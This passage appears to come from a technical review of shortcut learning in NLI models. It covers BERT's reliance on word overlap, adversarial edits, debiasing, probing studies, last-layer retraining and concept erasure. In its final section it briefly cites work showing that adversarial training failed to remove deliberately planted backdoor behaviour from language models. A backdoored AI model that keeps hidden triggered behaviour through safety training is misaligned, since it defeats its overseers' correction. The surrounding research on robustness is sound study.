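|---|---|
| MNLI only | 59.0% |
| First family of edits, mostly longer hypotheses | 56.6% |
| Six families | 62.3% |
| One adversary, for as many steps as the six | 62.3% |
| All 12 kinds of edit, 4,000 steps | 59.4% |
| All 12 kinds of edit, 12,000 steps | 63.3% |

*Peel, Don't Whack* interprets the initial fall as the effect that the theory predicts, in which removing one shortcut exposes another. The fall does fit the theory, but invalid edits may have caused some of it. A second NLI model disagreed with the labels of longer hypotheses more often than with those of any other kind of edit. The fall could also be due to chance, because each method had three training runs and a difference of 2.4 points is not much larger than the usual variation between runs.

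The recovery is even harder to attribute to the growing number of families, because a single adversary did just as well with the same amount of training. With all 12 kinds of edit, tripling the training steps raised the score by about four points. Tu and colleagues had already found that BERT keeps improving on HANS long after its MNLI score levels off.

Training on the edits protected BERT against similar edits. With all 12 kinds of edit and 4,000 steps, the share of rewritten pairs on which BERT changed its answer fell from 10.9% to 8.8%, while accuracy on HANS hardly changed. One reason is that pairs like those in HANS, with full word overlap but no entailment, made up at most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites.

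An automatic search for BERT's weaknesses never identified word overlap. A language model compared pairs that BERT misclassified or that were difficult for it with pairs it classified confidently, and generated explanations such as "Sentence complexity and structure". By contrast, a method that started with a hand-written description of the HANS cues reached 69.8%, higher than any rewriting-based method, but lowered the MNLI score by 1.3 points.

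## Does training remove the reliance or hide it?

After training on altered sentences, BERT classifies more of the misleading sentence pairs in HANS correctly. It may have stopped relying on word overlap, or it may have learned to override that cue only in sentences like the new training examples. The answer depends partly on what "removed" means.

### Four meanings of "removed"

A claim that training has removed a model's reliance on a cue can mean any of these:

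- The model passes the attack that supplied its new training examples. BERT did so when McCoy and colleagues trained it on pairs built like those in HANS.
- The model also passes attacks it has not seen. Results here were mixed, since BERT's practice with swapped nouns helped with relative clauses but not with passives.
- The cue no longer sways the answer. Label-preserving edits that change the cue can test this, as can label-changing edits that keep it.
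- Nobody can read the cue from the model's internal representations. A probe trained on them can't tell which sentence pairs contain it.

If no classifier can recover a cue from the numbers that reach a model's output layer, the output layer can't use the cue. A classifier may recover a cue that the model doesn't use, because the output layer can ignore information it receives. A model can also pass many attacks while the cue still influences its predictions, as long as better evidence outweighs the cue in those sentences.

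### Debiasing with a weak model

Much of the evidence on this question comes from debiasing, which keeps the original sentences but changes how much the model learns from each one. A weak model first learns to predict labels from the cue. It may be given only a few measurements, such as the share of words two sentences have in common, or it may be a network too small to learn much beyond simple patterns. Training the main model then gives more weight to the sentence pairs the weak model gets wrong.

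In a product of experts, the two models make a joint prediction during training:

*p* = softmax(log *p_b* + log *p_m*)

Here *p_b* contains the weak model's probabilities for the three labels, and *p_m* contains the main model's. The formula multiplies the two probabilities for each label and rescales the results to sum to one. Training penalises errors in this combined prediction, but afterwards the main model makes predictions alone.

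Debiased focal loss instead multiplies the main model's usual penalty by a weight:

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ (1 − *p_b*)^*γ* log *p_m*

Here, *p_b* and *p_m* are the probabilities that the two models give to the correct label, *N* is the number of examples, and *γ* controls how strongly the method favours examples where the cue doesn't predict the correct label.

Suppose every word of a hypothesis is in the premise. The weak model gives entailment a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. The main model gives 0.50 to entailment, 0.30 to neutral and 0.20 to contradiction. With *γ* = 2, the penalties are:

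| Correct label | Ordinary training | Product of experts | Debiased focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 1.20 | 3.45 | 1.09 |

Both methods make the misleading pair count far more than the pair that overlap solves. Neither penalises the main model for representing the cue.

### More robust models with more readable cues

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, examined how debiasing affects a model's representations. They trained BERT in the ordinary way and with several debiasing methods, then trained linear probes on the single vector that BERT produces for each sentence pair. One probe was trained to detect whether the premise contained every word of the hypothesis, another whether the hypothesis was an unbroken run of words from the premise, and a third whether the hypothesis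 contained negation words. Half of the examples for each probe had the property, so a probe could not succeed by always giving the same answer.

A probe's accuracy doesn't show how hard it was to train, so Mendelson and Belinkov also measured compression, which is based on the description length that Lovering and colleagues used. Imagine a sender who knows which pairs have full overlap and a receiver who has only BERT's vectors:

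1. The sender transmits the answers for the first 2% of the pairs, using one bit for each.
2. Both sides train the same probe on those answers, and the probe predicts the next block.
3. The sender transmits that block's answers, which takes few bits where the probe was confident and right.
4. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue with larger and larger blocks.

Compression is the number of answers divided by the number of bits used. A score of 1 means the vectors did not help. The overlap probe had about 18,500 training examples, so a compression of 3.2 corresponds to about 5,800 bits and a compression of 4.9 to about 3,800.

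The next table shows results for models trained on MNLI. The accuracy columns cover HANS pairs that share the property but whose premise does not entail the hypothesis.

| BERT model | Overlap, compression | Overlap, accuracy | Subsequence, compression | Subsequence, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | | 1.4 | |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | | 1.9 | |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
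| Product of experts, overlap measurements | 4.0 | 65.3% | 4.2 | 17.4% |
| Focal loss, overlap measurements | 4.0 | 67.4% | 4.4 | 28.4% |
| Product of experts, small network | 4.2 | 73.1% | 4.3 | 27.2% |
| Focal loss, small network | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

Ordinary training on MNLI made overlap easier to read from the models' representations than it was after pretraining, and debiasing made it easier still. The debiased models also did much better on the misleading pairs. Chance variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the largest gains in accuracy, since none of McCoy and colleagues' 100 ordinary copies of BERT scored above 55% on the overlap pairs. When Mendelson and Belinkov increased *γ* from 1 to 4 with the same debiasing method, the cues also became easier to read.

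They conclude that the harder a method pushes a model towards unbiased answers, the more of the bias its representations contain. They base this general claim on weak correlations between compression and robustness, calculated across six to eight debiased models at a time for seven combinations of cue and dataset. Six of the correlations were positive, from 0.29 to 0.76, and one was −0.26. None was statistically significant, which would have required a correlation of at least 0.81 with six models or 0.71 with eight.

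Readability and robustness also did not always rise together in individual models. On SNLI, two debiased models had lower overlap compression than the ordinary one (4.2 and 4.1, compared with 4.6) but did better on the misleading pairs. For negation on MNLI, one method raised compression from 2.4 to 2.9 without improving accuracy on hard examples. Still, the findings show that debiasing can improve a model's answers without making the cue any harder to read.

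Probe accuracy also rose less than the compression scores suggest. Probes detected overlap with 88.8% accuracy in the ordinary model and 93.0% in the model with the highest compression. Tests for nine general properties of sentences, such as tense and whether the subject is singular or plural, showed only very small increases after debiasing, so the representations did not become much more informative in general.

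All of these models were trained on ordinary sentences, with different penalties. Apparently no one has done an equivalent probing study of models trained on adversarial text, so we don't know whether training on swapped nouns or rewritten hypotheses has the same effect. Such examples might require the model to make similar distinctions, but they also introduce new wording and sometimes wrong labels.

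In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano and Dodge (2023) reduced thousands of correlations between single words and labels by reweighting the training data for NLI and duplicate-question detection. The trained models still showed strong signs of the corresponding biases, and the bias for pairs of adjacent words got worse. This fits Schwartz and Stanovsky's warning about shortcuts in word pairs.

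### Readable does not mean used

A probe can find information that plays no part in a model's decisions. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with a version of MNLI in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help a model choose between the three labels. Probes of networks trained on this data still identified tense with 78% to 83% accuracy on sentences in both tenses, about the same as for networks trained on equally large samples of ordinary MNLI.

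Much of this information came from the word vectors that the networks started with. When training began with random vectors, accuracy dropped to between 61% and 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

Next, they built an artificial task from strings of letters, in which one string "entailed" another if both began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. Probes could still detect whether the "c" was present well above chance, though smaller networks kept less of this useless information. The networks in these experiments were older and simpler than BERT, but the results still show that a successful probe doesn't prove that a network uses the information the probe detects.

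Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by deleting that property from its internal representations and checking whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing*, using BERT's original task of predicting words. Like Joshi and colleagues when they deleted word overlap, they repeatedly removed the directions that a linear probe used, until a new probe did no better than always choosing the most common answer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

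The table shows results for words that were visible to BERT, which it predicted correctly about 94% of the time before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
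| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could easily find where phrases start, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Removing part-of-speech information hurt them a great deal. For grammatical relations, the control shows how crude the method can be, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors destroys almost everything, whatever those dimensions represent.

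Whether BERT uses a property also depends on the layer tested and whether the target word is hidden. When it was hidden, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last one.

Both studies used trained classifiers to locate information. In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) instead fine-tune a language model on a single adversarial example and measure which other examples the change affects. If two sentences share a representation that the model uses for learning, training on one should affect how the model processes the other. The method found structured transfer in trained models but not in untrained ones, which makes it less likely to find incidental information. Applied to a debiased model, it could test whether training on one misleading pair affects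 others with full overlap.

### Why a robust model may need the cue

"Present but unused" is probably the wrong description of word overlap, because even a good model needs this cue. Joshi and colleagues use that point to explain Mendelson and Belinkov's results. A model that uses overlap properly combines it with other features, and a probe can recover it from the combination.

They tested the idea on small networks that classified sequences of ten numbers. In one task, the label depended only on whether the first two numbers were equal. In the other, the presence of a 2 reversed the label. They varied how strongly a 2 correlated with the label in the training data. As the correlation weakened, the presence of a 2 became harder to read from the network in the first task, where it was irrelevant, but stayed easy to read in the second, even with no correlation.

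They then trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI and measured the compression of two cues, word overlap and exclamation marks, which this time they added mostly to neutral hypotheses.

| Training | Overlap | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balanced sample | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 48.5 |

The contrast between the cues is clear only for the balanced sample. Product of experts made the exclamation marks slightly harder for a probe to detect, and focal loss made them slightly easier. A probe could still detect them with 97.7% accuracy after the model was trained on the balanced sample. So a cue can remain detectable because the model needs it or because nothing in training pushes the model to discard it.

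The product-of-experts formula helps explain the difference between the two cues. The joint prediction is best when it matches the true probability of each label. For that, the main model's probabilities must be proportional to

*p*(label | pair) / *p_b*(label | cue)

If the cue carries no information about the rest of the pair once the label is known, it cancels out of this fraction and the main model can ignore it. Exclamation marks added without regard to the sentence nearly meet this condition. Overlap does not cancel, because whether two nouns have swapped places matters only if both sentences contain those nouns. The main model therefore needs to represent overlap even if the weak model has learned it perfectly.

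For overlap and negation, it is therefore better to test whether the model answers correctly when the cue suggests the wrong answer than to try to make the cue unreadable from the model's representation. Removing the feature from the representation is a safer goal when the feature is irrelevant, such as a director's name in a review.

### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier's final layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. Researchers can retrain this layer alone and leave the rest of the network unchanged. If the model becomes robust, its representations must already have contained the information it needed, and the spurious cue must still be as easy to read from them as before.

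Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found this pattern in image classifiers trained to tell land birds from water birds in pictures whose backgrounds usually matched the type of bird. When the backgrounds matched in 95% of the training pictures, the network's accuracy was 73.8% on the worst group and 93.7% on plain grey backgrounds. When they matched in every training picture, the figures were 38.4% and 94.0%. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%, so the misleading backgrounds had barely reduced what the other networks learned about birds.

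Retraining the last layer on a small set of pictures with balanced backgrounds matched or outperformed methods that needed much more computation on standard tests. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) adds that the gains from a leading robust training method, which minimises error on the worst group, came largely from better weights in the last layer rather than from better features.

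Retraining the last layer can only recover information that reaches it. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network to recognise cars and trucks in the lower half of a picture, with a handwritten digit above as an easier clue. The network still learned to recognise the vehicles well when the digit matched the label in 99% of the training pictures, but much of the information about the vehicles was missing when it always matched. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) found that networks can also discard important information before the last layer, and that retraining a classifier on features from all layers improves results on the worst-performing groups.

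NLI seems to be a harder case. In Ravuru and Srivastava's comparison of debiasing methods, retraining only the last layer lowered BERT's MNLI accuracy by 3.4 points without a compensating gain in robustness. Accuracy on neutral pairs with a negation word, where the negation shortcut misleads, fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. Part of the trouble may have been technical, since three runs that followed Kirichenko and colleagues' original recipe more closely reached MNLI accuracies of 52%, 72% and 80%.

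The same approach worked best of those they tried on online comments labelled for toxicity, where it raised accuracy on the worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%. Each group combined one of eight identities, such as Christian or Black, with a toxic or harmless label. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a new last layer is enough here because BERT already separates toxic from harmless comments well. They suggest that the NLI cues need changes deeper in the network because they are spread over three labels. Another possibility, based on Hameed and colleagues' finding, is that BERT represents who did what to whom in earlier layers but loses some of that information before the last one.

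### Discounting a cue or erasing it

Ravuru and Srivastava compared several other remedies for the cues their tests had confirmed. The figures below are averages over three training runs of BERT. The first three columns give accuracy on HANS pairs in which the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

| Method | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% | 52.4% |
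| Retraining the whole model on balanced groups | 27.2% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 56.8% |
| Product of experts | 54.3% | 15.3% | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| Product of experts with reweighting | 55.5% | 19.3% | 34.7% | 65.0% |
| Erasing the cue directions | 50.2% | 35.8% | 34.3% | 57.3% |

Reweighting gives extra weight to uncommon combinations of cue and label. Combined with product of experts, it raised BERT's HANS score by 12.6 points while keeping MNLI accuracy within 1.2 points of the original. But the model still accepted four in five of the misleading subsequence pairs, and its scores on the overlap pairs varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points. RoBERTa started higher and gained less, going from 74.5% to 78.6%.

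Concept erasure, which removes the cue directions, lowered BERT's score on MNLI by about 15 points. The erased cues included negation as well as overlap, and a model that can't detect "not" will misclassify many ordinary contradictions. Erasure did better than product of experts on misleading subsequence pairs, but partly because the model predicted "entailment" less often overall. Its accuracy on HANS pairs that are entailed fell to 72%, while the other methods kept it above 97%.

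Erasure did similar damage on film reviews, lowering accuracy on IMDB from 92.1% to 72.2%, while the other methods stayed within half a point of the original. The "cues" in these reviews were words such as "superb" and "terrible", which BERT did not misuse. These results agree with what Joshi and colleagues found when they deleted word overlap from RoBERTa.

Milder suppression can also go too far. On the toxicity data, Ravuru and Srivastava compared two versions of product of experts, one based on their own patterns, most of which concern identity groups, and one based on a list of insults. For all eight groups, the first was more accurate on harmless comments but less accurate on toxic ones. A model that gives less weight to the mention of a group wrongly flags fewer harmless comments, but it may miss abuse directed at that group.

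The researchers repeated their earlier test of editing the cues out of texts to see whether the cues still affected BERT's answers. Product of experts reduced the resulting change in BERT's probabilities by 52% on average, and retraining on balanced groups reduced it by 60% to 62%. Both methods therefore reduced the cues' measured influence but did not eliminate it.

The target for the cues' measured effect should not be zero, because the edits are imperfect. A smaller effect also isn't always an improvement. Retraining only the last layer reduced the measured influence of the cues by 62%, more than product of experts did, but it made BERT worse on the neutral pairs with negation. A model that has become less certain of all its predictions will also show smaller changes when a cue is removed. Evaluations therefore need to measure both the cues' influence and accuracy on misleading examples.

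### Can a suppressed cue come back?

If a model still represents a cue, later training could restore the model's reliance on it. For example, retraining only the last layer on balanced data can reduce the influence of an image's background, but retraining it again on unbalanced data could increase that influence without any change to the lower layers.

Mendelson and Belinkov's results suggest that the risk might even be greater after debiasing. Lovering and colleagues found that models tend to choose the feature that is easiest to extract, and debiasing made overlap easier to extract. But debiasing may also have made sentence structure easier to use, which would reduce the risk. We can't tell which effect is larger from the compression of the cue alone.

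A direct test would fine-tune an ordinary model and a debiased model on new data in which overlap predicts the label. If the debiased model's accuracy on HANS fell to the ordinary model's level within a few hundred steps, the earlier training would have suppressed the shortcut without making the model resistant to it. If its accuracy stayed higher, the earlier training would have made a more durable change. The probing and debiasing studies above don't include such a test. In a more general setting, *Sleeper Agents* (2024) found that adversarial training failed to remove a deliberately planted behaviour from language models, though *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) reports progress with a method that perturbs internal representations instead of text.

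One way around the problem is to change the input instead of the model. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses a second language model to rewrite each text so that a known shortcut takes a different value and the rest of the content stays the same. The classifier is unchanged, so there is no suppressed tendency for later training to restore, but the protection lasts only as long as inputs are rewritten. The method's theory also assumes that the shortcut can change without affecting the part of the text that reflects the label, so it doesn't cover cues such as negation in NLI.
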